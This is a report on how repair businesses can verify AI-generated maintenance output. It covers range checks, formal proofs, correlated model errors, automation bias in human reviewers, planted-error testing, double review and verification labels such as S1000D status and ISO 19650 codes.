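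Asking the manufacturer makes more sense when the answer depends on design information the site doesn't have, such as the loads a bracket carries. A useful request gives the serial number, measurements, photographs, the machine's operating history and one specific question. A vague question such as "Is it safe to weld this?" will probably lead to more questions. A model can help draft the request and suggest measurements to include. The site should ask whether the reply is a formal instruction or one engineer's opinion, and whether it applies to other machines.

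Either route may end in approval limited to one job. The approval should name the machine, the defect, the repair and any conditions, such as a lower operating pressure or an inspection after 50 hours. The main danger is that the repair works and somebody reuses the text on another machine with a longer crack or different steel. Software can reduce this risk by attaching the approval to one work order and excluding it from searches for other jobs.

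If nobody can assess the case, the manufacturer doesn't reply, and a failure could hurt someone, the machine should stay out of service. Managers may find this hard to accept when a model has given a confident answer, but that answer hasn't added any information about the machine.

### Checks that software can do

Software can do some of the comparison, and fatigue doesn't affect it. The simplest check is a range limit, which rejects any value outside set bounds. The bounds have to be narrow to be useful. A general range of 80 to 200 N·m for wheel bolts would accept the incorrect torque of 149 N·m, while a limit of 110 N·m plus or minus 5% for that particular car would reject it. The program also has to convert units before comparing, or it will treat 110 lb-ft as 110 N·m and accept it.

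A part-number lookup can confirm that a part exists, fits the machine's serial number and is still current, but not that the machine needs it.

A program can also compare the output word for word with the source and highlight every difference. This is a good way to find a dropped "not" or a missing warning, but it won't reveal that the text comes from the wrong page of the right manual. It also works poorly when the model has paraphrased the whole procedure, because nearly every line will differ.

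For torque values and similar data, it is better to have the model only identify the bolt and let ordinary software copy the value and unit from the manufacturer's database. An expert still has to check that the model chose the right bolt, but nobody has to look for a mistyped number.

All of these checks depend on an accurate digital copy of the source, which can be hard to produce. *Evaluation of an AI-aided Document Framework* (Stoppa, Katabathula and Frank, 2025) describes a database of aviation rules being built at the German Aerospace Center. The team's early attempts to detect headings automatically failed because the documents' formats varied too much. They concluded that checking every entry by hand would be extremely laborious, so they are testing random spot checks. Each entry has a field for its verification status.

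Spot checks can show roughly how many entries are wrong, but not which ones. A 1% error rate in a database of 50,000 entries would leave 500 errors, and one of them might be a brake torque. A repair business should therefore check its high-risk values one by one.

### What a formal proof covers

For the software that some machines depend on, a computer can sometimes check a formal proof instead of only comparing text. A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a program has a stated property for every permitted input, written so that a separate program can check each step. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the firm Theorem in which the company's model, Claude, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years.

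The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. A fuzz test can try only some of the possible inputs, while a proof covers all of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs show each tested program would exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, for any input under 64 MB. Claude wrote the proofs, and a proof checker called Rocq verified them. The project took a few weeks.

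The proofs are much stronger evidence than an expert's reading of the code, but they cover only the stated property. They apply to 239 specified entry points in a mathematical model of one type of processor, running one thread with a fixed amount of memory. They do not show that the libraries are free of other bugs.

A program that should stop a pump at 10 bar might contain a limit of 16 bar instead. A proof that the program never crashes would still be valid, but the pump would run to 16 bar. An engineer could ask for a proof that the program sends a stop command whenever the reading exceeds 10 bar. But somebody would still have to take the 10 bar limit from the approved source, and the proof would not show whether the pressure sensor is accurate.

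Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the same point about software in general in *The proof is in the spec*. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in arguing that customers still need expert help, but their examples are convincing. In one, researchers gave a model a deliberately false statement to translate into formal mathematics: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct result is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies 5 by 9. The model's translation required x to be a whole number. No whole-number power of 3 equals 5, so the "if" part can never be true, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption. A proof checker would therefore accept a proof of the translation, even though the original statement is false.

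Another of their examples resembles the mistakes that models make about vehicle parts. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database program Etcd carries out a standard procedure called Raft. Claude essentially described the textbook version of Raft, and its description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, such descriptions scored near 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real code.

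Anthropic's project reduced this risk by proving properties of the compiled programs instead of a model's description of them. When a site receives a proof along with AI-written control software, the expert's work shifts to checking the statement of the property, which may be a few lines long, and the assumptions about the hardware.

### Why a second model's agreement is weak evidence

An expert can ask a second model whether an answer is right in a few seconds and at almost no cost. If the second model disagrees, the expert has a good reason to look harder. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because both models may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages or searched the same outdated manual, in which case the expert is counting one source twice.

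In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake by comparing 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Checking one leading model's output with another may therefore not provide a very independent check.

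The researchers also used some models to grade others. A grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It underrated models more accurate than itself.

Other kinds of task show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Overlapping training data is one likely reason. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that three models classifying students' difficulties in mathematics agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the human reference labels. They also agreed more than the two human raters did before resolving their differences. A manager who saw only the models' agreement could easily have mistaken it for accuracy.

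The best evidence for using a second model comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). Liu had several models from different companies solve each problem separately, then used their most common answer to choose among 12 candidate solutions. On 30 hard math competition problems, this picked a correct solution 56.7% of the time. The rate was 36.7% when using the majority answer from repeated runs of one model, and 30% when one model scored the candidates, which is the method closest to asking a chatbot "Are you sure?"

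Liu's mathematics also explains why the method has a limit. The chance that every model on a panel of M gives the same wrong answer is

s^M × (the chance that all M are wrong)

where s is the chance that a model, when wrong, picks the most tempting wrong answer. Suppose each model is right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, two models would both be wrong on 1% of questions and four models on 0.01%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, Liu's formula gives 5.5% for two models and about 3% for four. Doubling the size of the panel has then removed less than half of the shared errors.

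In Liu's tests, the whole panel agreed on a wrong answer for none of the 30 competition problems but for 14.3% of the questions in a broad knowledge test. Liu attributes part of the higher rate to the multiple-choice format, which makes matching wrong answers more likely. Still, a torque value is more like a knowledge question than a competition problem, because nobody can derive the manufacturer's figure by reasoning.

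A site that uses a second model should give it the original question and the current manual, but not the first model's answer. The site can then move answers the models disagree on to the front of the expert's queue. In the wheel-bolt example, two models working from memory might both answer 110 lb-ft, and the expert would still have to open the manual.

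## Why reviewers miss errors and what reduces the misses

An expert can have the right manual open and still approve a wrong answer, because reading the answer first affects where the expert looks and what seems worth checking. This effect, called automation bias, leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice, as when a mechanic overtightens a bolt because a model gave the wrong torque. An omission error is overlooking a problem the machine didn't mention, as when a mechanic reassembles a brake without bleeding it because the model's instructions left that step out.

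### Experiments with an imperfect cockpit aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one of the founding experiments, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students each completed eight short flights on a desktop simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

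Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the gauges or the map would have shown the mistake.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. But a repair business can't rely on that average if the few events the aid gets wrong are the ones that injure people.

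Siddique (2026) reports in *The Competence Shadow* that a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey traced automation bias to the way human attention works rather than to carelessness. If so, telling reviewers to be careful won't achieve much, and a signature line may not either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people.

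### Wrong advice from language models

The clearest recent evidence comes from doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

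Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20 points) and put the correct diagnosis first 18 points less often. Both figures are averages over all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the gap in correct first diagnoses was about 37 points in the cases with errors.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports a controlled experiment on a task more like checking a repair instruction. In it, 86 Python programmers judged assertions of varying quality. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true at some point in a program, so it is short, definite and checkable. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

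Engineering students did much better in a Duke University study, *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026). The 38 students judged GPT-5.1's answers to four physics problems, two answered correctly and two incorrectly. They accepted only 7.9% of the wrong answers and rejected 21.1% of the right ones. This is evidence against the idea that people believe whatever a model writes. But the students had only four answers to check, half of them wrong, and nothing else to do. A mechanic repairing a car rarely works under such conditions. Students who used AI more often tended to detect fewer errors.

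None of these studies tested mechanics, so the size of the effect may be different for them. A mechanic can put a meter on the circuit, whereas a doctor reading a written case can't examine the patient. People also take more care over their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that matched their work. Three of the nine did too, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign in doctors' notes that they had adopted the model's assessments. But it compared groups of notes, so it can't show whether the doctors would have caught a wrong assessment.

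The 14-point drop is therefore probably too high an estimate for an experienced mechanic working on a familiar pump, though it may be about right for a tired mechanic reading on a phone about an unfamiliar one.

Aircraft maintainers say they are wary of AI, but that may not protect them much from its errors. In a survey of 102 maintainers (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2026, *Trust in AI in Commercial Aviation Maintenance*), only 37% trusted AI to assist with maintenance tasks, and 96% thought it at least somewhat important to be able to override it. Skitka's students were also wary, estimating that the aid announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

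A small exercise with aerospace students gives some idea of what reviewers find when they use a checklist. In Joslin's *AI and the Loss of Critical Thinking (A-LOC)*, eight graduate students asked a language model to name the biggest regulatory obstacle to drones. They then used a checklist to review its answer, including whether the sources existed and supported the claims. The main answer, limits on flying drones beyond the pilot's sight, was defensible. But the students found outdated information, unsupported statements and omissions of recent developments. One answer cited two sources that the students could not trace.

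The exercise had no comparison group without the checklist and no count of the faults the students missed, so it can't show that the checklist helped. It also concerned regulation rather than repair, and a vague answer about regulation wastes a researcher's time.

### Why wrong answers get through

Alberdi et al. (2009) consider "over-reliance" a misleading term because it suggests that people simply trust machines too much. They argue that the errors have several causes, and that training or new procedures won't deal with all of them.

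Fluent writing is one reason reviewers miss errors. ITPro's *ChatGPT gives wrong answers to programming questions* reports a study in which people judged answers to programming questions. Asked why they had missed errors, seven of 12 participants mentioned clear explanations and easy-to-read solutions. A crossed-out number or a "probably" in a colleague's note can alert a mechanic to a possible error, but a model may write its wrong answers in the same tidy prose as its right ones, without such clues.

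A model's answer also directs the reviewer's attention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 experienced developers reviewed small programs containing planted faults. In some of the 72 reviews, the developers started from a review written by ChatGPT. They kept 89% of its points and looked mostly at the lines it mentioned. They found more low-severity faults than developers who worked without it, but not more high-severity ones.

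In other reviews, the developers started from a list of every planted fault, which the researchers presented as the work of AI. They still saved no time, because they had to check each comment against the code. They also focused on the faults listed, as they did when the list was imperfect. ChatGPT has improved a great deal since 2024 and would probably find more of the serious faults today, but a better model won't necessarily make reviewers search more widely.

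In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one if doing so took extra work. Review software often creates this problem by letting reviewers approve an answer with one tap but requiring them to fill in a form to reject it. A site could ask for the manual page number in both cases, so that approving and rejecting take about the same effort.

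Rare errors make checking feel pointless. If a model is wrong once in 200 outputs, a reviewer who approves all 200 unread is right 199 times and may not learn about the error for months. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

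Experience helped but didn't come close to removing the problem. The study can't show how much of the fall came from those ten good suggestions, and its suggestions didn't come from a language model. Skitka's results do point the same way, since students who thought the aid was less reliable made fewer errors.

Time pressure seems to make errors worse without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI system's estimate (again not a language model's) and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, wrong advice overturned a correct judgement 38 times, or about 7%. That rate was the same with and without time pressure, but under pressure the experts' final estimates were further from the truth. The 7% understates how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement, because many of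 the 560 assessments didn't involve both.

### Too much to review

A reviewer who has six hours a day for checking and needs 12 minutes per output can check 30 outputs a day. If the model starts producing 60 a day, either the queue grows by 150 in a working week or the reviewer halves the time spent on each output. The hurried checks are more likely to last, because a manager will notice a growing queue but probably not shorter checks.

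Software companies were the first to face this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, but the share that the firm later reverted did not rise.

This is evidence that quality doesn't have to collapse when volume grows. But the same share of twice as many changes still means twice as many reverts, and reverts count only the faults that somebody noticed. A stripped thread or a wiped disk is also harder to restore than yesterday's code, which programmers can usually bring back in minutes. A repair business would need to count comebacks and failures over a much longer period before its own figures were as reassuring.

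*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 developers, suggests that many have stopped reading AI-written code closely. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line before running it, and 99% had accepted code that turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported fewer such bugs, with a correlation of −0.53. The data are self-reported, and careful readers may differ in other ways, but reading the code probably makes some difference.

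### Answering before seeing the model's answer

If reviewers write down their own answer before seeing the model's, the model's answer can't influence it. For a torque value, the reviewer looks up the bolt in the manual and records the figure before displaying the model's. For a diagnosis, the mechanic first records the two or three most likely causes and the test that would distinguish them.

Decent evidence supports asking reviewers to decide for themselves before they see a model's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which this reduced over-reliance. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) adds that such measures often make software less pleasant to use, so people may look for ways around them. For example, a mechanic in a hurry could type "don't know" every time the software asks for a decision.

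The pathology experts had recorded their own estimates first, yet they still abandoned 38 correct judgements after wrong advice, compared with 29 mistakes they corrected after good advice. Recording an estimate doesn't stop reviewers from abandoning it, but it does leave a record of the change, so the software can ask for a reason whenever a reviewer replaces their own figure with the model's.

Siddique argues for a variant in safety engineering, where the usual task is to list everything that could go wrong with a machine. The engineer makes a list alone, then asks the model what is missing. This way the model can catch omissions without narrowing the engineer's own list. The argument is theoretical, and its figure of 60% to 70% of effort going into verifying the AI's findings is an estimate. Still, the argument fits what Tufano and colleagues observed in the developers.

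The main drawback of having the expert answer first is the time it takes. If the expert has to write the whole procedure before seeing the model's version, the site has little reason to use the model. It makes more sense to ask for an independent answer only on the values and steps that could hurt someone if they are wrong.

### Showing the evidence

Showing a reviewer where an answer came from can help or harm the review, depending on how easy it makes checking the answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly reports that people defer more to a machine as its answers get harder to verify.

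In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested different forms of explanation on 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases, either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

| What the radiologist saw | How often they gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model | Accuracy compared with no AI |
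|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25% to 31% | 5.0 points higher, not significant |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 63% to 80% | 2.5 points higher, not significant |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 12.2 points higher |

A ranked list can lead reviewers to miss errors, which is surprising because it looks like the more cautious design. A mechanic who sees five possible causes of a fault may feel that the alternatives have already been weighed and accept the top one.

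The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is less certain than the table suggests. GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so the radiologists in that group got better advice. The advantage remained after one statistical adjustment for this, but it disappeared when the researchers analyzed only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong.

For repair work, the most useful evidence is the manual page itself, opened at the right paragraph by ordinary software. A citation written by the model is a poor substitute. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* notes that clickable sources influence people's trust in AI and warns that a source may be fabricated.

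*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of a simpler signal with 72 doctors. All the doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's suggestions on six cases, and the suggestions for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been in tests, along with a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. A site that copies the idea should also expect a green light when all the models share a mistake.

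### Planting known errors

A site can slip outputs with known errors into the review queue and count how many the reviewer catches. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. The share caught estimates the detection rate, which the site needs for the cost threshold that decides which outputs an expert reviews. If a reviewer catches 21 of 30 planted errors, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 83%.

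The planted errors have to resemble real ones. A reviewer who catches a torque of 9,000 N·m may still overlook a missing warning, so the set should include omissions and values from the wrong variant. To keep the test from causing an accident, the software must hold back every planted output, even if the reviewer approves it, and tell the reviewer about it soon afterwards.

Planting errors should also reduce misses, since a reviewer who finds an error every day has more reason to keep looking than one who finds two a year, but the evidence is thin. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a classroom tool that puts small, realistic bugs into AI-written code so that students practise reviewing it. Such practice may not help a qualified technician catch more errors a year later. Reviewers may also resent planted errors if managers use the results to punish people, so it is better to announce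 the practice in advance and use the scores to adjust training and workload.

### Limiting the workload

The pathology results suggest that extra time alone won't stop experts from following wrong advice. Limiting the number of outputs they review is still worthwhile, because they need time to check claims against the manual. Miller and colleagues describe an aviation workforce with too few technicians and frequent mandatory overtime, and cite estimates that fatigue contributes to 20% to 30% of maintenance incidents.

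A site can use planted errors to set its review limit. Suppose that over several months a reviewer catches 80% of them in the first two hours of a shift and 55% in the last two. The site could then move outputs in the high consequence class to the start of the shift and end reviewing earlier. When the queue exceeds the limit, the extra outputs should stay unverified until the next day. Mechanics can work from the manual in the meantime.

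### Two reviewers

If one reviewer catches 70% of errors, 30% slip through. With a second reviewer who is equally good, and whose misses are independent of the first reviewer's, the share that both miss is

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

or 9%. If both reviewers miss exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing and 30% still slip through.

The true figure usually lies between the two, even when the reviewers never confer, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each reviewer catches 95% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer catches 45%. Each reviewer still catches 70% overall. But both miss 0.25% of the easy errors (0.05 × 0.05) and about 30% of the hard ones (0.55 × 0.55), so about 15% of all errors get through. Nearly all of these are hard errors, such as missing steps.

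People may also try less hard when they know that somebody else is checking. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. If each of our two reviewers relaxes and catches only 45% of errors, both will miss about 30%, which is the same share that one reviewer used to miss alone.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with the flight simulator, using 48 pairs of students and 48 students working alone. The pairs missed unannounced events and followed wrong instructions as often as the individuals did. Two features of the experiment weaken it as evidence against double review. Both members of a pair saw the same aid, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. But many workplaces do second checks in much the same way, with a colleague seeing the model's answer and the first reviewer's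 tick before adding their own.

In the same experiment, teaching the students about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and adding the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions made no difference.

A second review is more useful if it differs from the first. One reviewer can check the claims in the output, while the other looks only for omissions, without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of good outputs and either can stop a job, they may hold up nearly 10% of the good ones. That many delays would be acceptable for brake repairs but not for oil filter changes.

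### When the model is more accurate than the expert

When an expert and a model disagree, the expert may be the one who is wrong. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) compared the company's diagnostic system with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Had the physicians been able to overrule the system whenever they disagreed with it, they might have made many of its answers worse.

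Trials of doctors working with a model support this concern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which AI improved doctors' scores, but doctors with AI did not reliably outscore the AI alone.

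Sending only the model's low-confidence answers to people does not necessarily prevent missed errors, because questions that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a model answered 122 questions with low confidence and got 76 of them wrong. On those 76, people working without assistance were right only 19.3% of the time.

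The harm comes mainly from rejecting good answers. Take p and d from the cost formula, the share of outputs that are right and the share of errors caught, and let f be the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Assume that the reviewer replaces every caught error with a right answer and every wrongly rejected answer with a wrong one. The share that is right after review is then

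p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × d

The Duke students caught 92.1% of the errors and rejected 21.1% of the right answers. If they reviewed a model that was right 95% of the time at the same rates, accuracy would fall to about 80%. Their review would raise accuracy only for models that were right less than about 81% of the time. The students might reject fewer answers from a model they knew to be good, but the example shows that a reviewer who catches most errors can still lower accuracy by rejecting right answers.

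The formula assumes that a reviewer who rejects an answer substitutes their own opinion. In repair work, a reviewer can instead look up anything covered by the approved manual, so they don't have to be smarter than the model. If a mechanic doubts a correct torque value and looks it up, the job takes five minutes longer, but the torque is still correct.

Diagnosis is different, because a mechanic can't look up in the manual what is wrong with a particular machine. The expert's advantage is access to the equipment. The physicians in Microsoft's study had no patient in front of them, but a mechanic can smell burnt insulation, feel play in a bearing, or see that somebody has fitted a hose from another model. The mechanic may also remember that a pump has had three new seals in a year, which suggests a bent shaft. Even a very capable model can't take these facts into account if nobody included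 them in the question.

This reply fails for a reviewer who approves outputs from an office and sees only the text that the model saw. It also fails when the fault leaves nothing to see or feel, as with an intermittent software error, and when the model has years of sensor readings and work orders, more than any mechanic could read. Memory is also a weak source of history. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to remember seeing expected cues that had never appeared, and a mechanic could likewise misremember which pump got a new part.

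The expert's knowledge of the machine may also be most useful before the model answers. If a mechanic tells the model about the burnt smell and the three seals, it may well reach a better diagnosis than the mechanic would. If so, the site should ask its experts to inspect the machine and report what they find, and give them less freedom to overrule a diagnosis on instinct. They should still be able to stop a dangerous job, because wrongly delaying a repair usually does less harm than wrongly performing one.

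A site can find out whether its experts improve the model's diagnoses by recording the original and changed versions, then checking after the repair which was right. If the changes made 12 diagnoses better and 30 worse, the experts should have to support any further change with a measurement. If they made 30 better and 12 worse, the site has good reason to keep paying for the experts' judgement.

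## Marking outputs that nobody has verified

Many outputs reach a mechanic without expert approval, either because a mistake in them would do little harm or because the expert hasn't reviewed them yet. The mechanic then needs a verification mark, a label that shows whether anybody has checked the text and, if so, how and against what. The familiar label "AI-generated" doesn't help much because it is an origin mark, which shows only that AI produced the text.

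An origin mark shows whether AI wrote a text, not whether anyone has verified it. If a workshop used only origin marks, an AI-drafted oil-change checklist would carry a warning even after a technician had compared it with the manual line by line. A torque figure that somebody chalked on the workshop wall in 2009 would carry no warning, even though nobody remembers where it came from.

### Why labelling laws deal with origin

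Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list its four duties. Companies that provide chatbots must tell people they are dealing with AI. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must add machine-readable marks to the output. Organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must inform the people exposed to it. Anyone who professionally publishes deep fakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, must disclose that AI made them.

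According to the guidelines, these duties are meant to reduce impersonation, deception, fraud and large-scale manipulation. Disclosing an output's origin suits that purpose, since someone who gets a call in their manager's voice mainly needs to know whether the manager is speaking. But an output's origin doesn't establish whether 110 N·m is the correct torque for a wheel bolt, so a repair assistant could comply fully with Article 50 while displaying the wrong figure. The law also exempts AI that only helps with standard editing, so a wrong procedure that a person wrote and a model tidied up may carry no mark.

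Checking does matter in one part of the article, which exempts publishers from labelling public-interest text that has had human review or editorial control, provided that somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the review has to be substantive and that any material change by AI after sign-off cancels the exception. A workshop could usefully copy that last rule by treating an approved procedure as unverified once a model rewrites it.

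The exception is also a poor model because it lets publishers leave the label off reviewed text. A reader who sees no label can't tell whether someone reviewed the text, the law didn't apply or the publisher forgot. Most repair instructions fall outside the labelling duty anyway. A published recall notice might count as public-interest text, but a work card for one garage probably wouldn't.

Labelling rules elsewhere also focus on whether AI made the content. China has required visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and California's AI Transparency Act covers AI-made images, video and audio. Neither requires anyone to record whether the content is correct.

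### Marks that engineers already use

Engineering has had verification marks for decades. S1000D is an international specification for technical manuals for aircraft, ships, vehicles and other equipment. It divides a manual into data modules, each of which might describe one component or one task. According to S1000D's website, every module has an identification and status section, which people use to manage quality assurance, among other things.

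That section can contain the entry "unverified", or it can record how somebody verified the module. PTC's *Verification Page*, a help page for software that manages such manuals, lists three types of verification: "tabtop" (at a desk), "onobject" (on the product itself) and "ttandoo" (both). Somebody at a desk can spot a torque in the wrong unit, but they have to try the job on the equipment to find that the wrench doesn't fit behind the pump. The main weakness for AI output is that one status covers the whole module, which may contain dozens of claims.

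The US military manual specification *MIL-PRF-85337B(AS)* also treats a manual as unvalidated until the contractor has met a list of conditions, beginning with an engineering review.

Drawings carry simpler marks. A designer stamps an early version "preliminary, not for construction" so that others can comment on it or estimate costs but won't build from it. Texas rules for licensed engineers require a preliminary document that leaves the engineer's control to show its purpose, the engineer's name and licence number, and the release date. The suggested wording also lists what the document is not for, such as construction, bidding or permits.

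Building projects that follow ISO 19650, the international standard for managing building information, use a longer series of codes. The standard defines only four states (work in progress, shared, published and archived). The blog post *Ever wondered where those ISO Status Codes S1, S2, S3, etc., come* (2025) traces the finer codes to an annex in the British edition. Autodesk's *Status Codes* lists them and classes shared documents as non-contractual and published ones as contractual.

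The table shows roughly what each mark lets a reader do. For S1000D and drawing stamps, it reflects ordinary practice, which a project's contract or rules can change.

| Mark | What the reader may do |
|---|---|
| S1000D: unverified | Review the module or take part in a supervised trial of it |
| S1000D: verified at a desk | Follow it if the project accepts a desk check for that kind of task |
| S1000D: verified on the product | Follow it on the versions of the equipment that the module covers |
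| Drawing: not for construction | Comment, plan and estimate, but not build or order parts |
| Drawing: issued for construction | Build from it until a newer revision replaces it |
| ISO 19650, S0: initial status | Nothing outside the team that is writing it |
| S1: suitable for coordination | Fit other designs around it and expect it to change |
| S2: suitable for information | Read it for background |
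| S3: suitable for review and comment | Look for technical faults and report them |
| S4: suitable for stage approval | Decide whether to approve it |
| A: authorised and accepted | Rely on it under the contract |
| B: partial sign-off, with comments | Use the accepted parts and resolve the comments |
| CR: as-constructed record | Use it as the record of what the builder built |

The ISO 19650 suitability codes mainly indicate how a document may be used. *What is the purpose of ISO 19650 suitability codes?* (2025) explains that a team shares an S1 document while still developing it, so that other teams can integrate it with their own work and comment on it. A similar code would work for AI output. "Suitable for fault-finding" would let a mechanic use a model's list of likely causes to decide what to measure first, but would not authorize anyone to order a new gearbox.

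The short codes are easy to misread, though. S4, "suitable for stage approval", means that a document is ready for somebody to approve, but an outsider could take the phrase to mean that it has passed. A mechanic's screen should show the permission in plain words, and only the software should use the code.

### What a good mark contains

"Unverified" is a start, but on its own it doesn't tell a mechanic what to do next. A useful mark has eight parts.

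| Part | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Status | Unverified, verified or rejected, and for a verified output, the kind of check |
| Claim covered | The exact statement, including the equipment it applies to |
| Permitted use | What the reader may do now, and any tempting use that is off limits |
| Model and version | Enough detail to find other outputs from the same version |
| Sources consulted | The documents that the software opened for this answer, with revision and page |
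| Unchecked matters | What somebody would still have to confirm |
| Responsible person | Who has to get the output checked or answer questions about it |
| Expiry | A date or event after which the mark no longer permits any use |

People tend to be careless about which claim a check covers. In a wind-turbine archive that Malyi and colleagues labelled with a model, one technician's note recorded only the replacement of degraded pads on a brake disc. The model reasonably gave the failure as worn or heat-damaged pads. But it also proposed a cause that the note doesn't mention, normal wear accelerated by repeated braking and high temperatures. The model had drawn such causes from groups of similar records. Malyi later checked the failure names in a sample of the archive, but not the causes. If the database had one "verified" box for each row, an engineer might take the cause as verified too.

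A model's training text doesn't count as a source consulted, because nobody can tell which sentence in it led to the answer. So if the software opened no documents, the mark should list no sources.

An unverified output must never become approved because its expiry date has passed. The software should instead hide the output or send it back to the responsible person.

### A filled-in example

In the 2023 study of vehicle materials, one of the model's predictions for the engine valves rocker arm was aluminium. A parts catalogue that displayed this prediction could mark it as follows. The dates, reference number and job title are invented.

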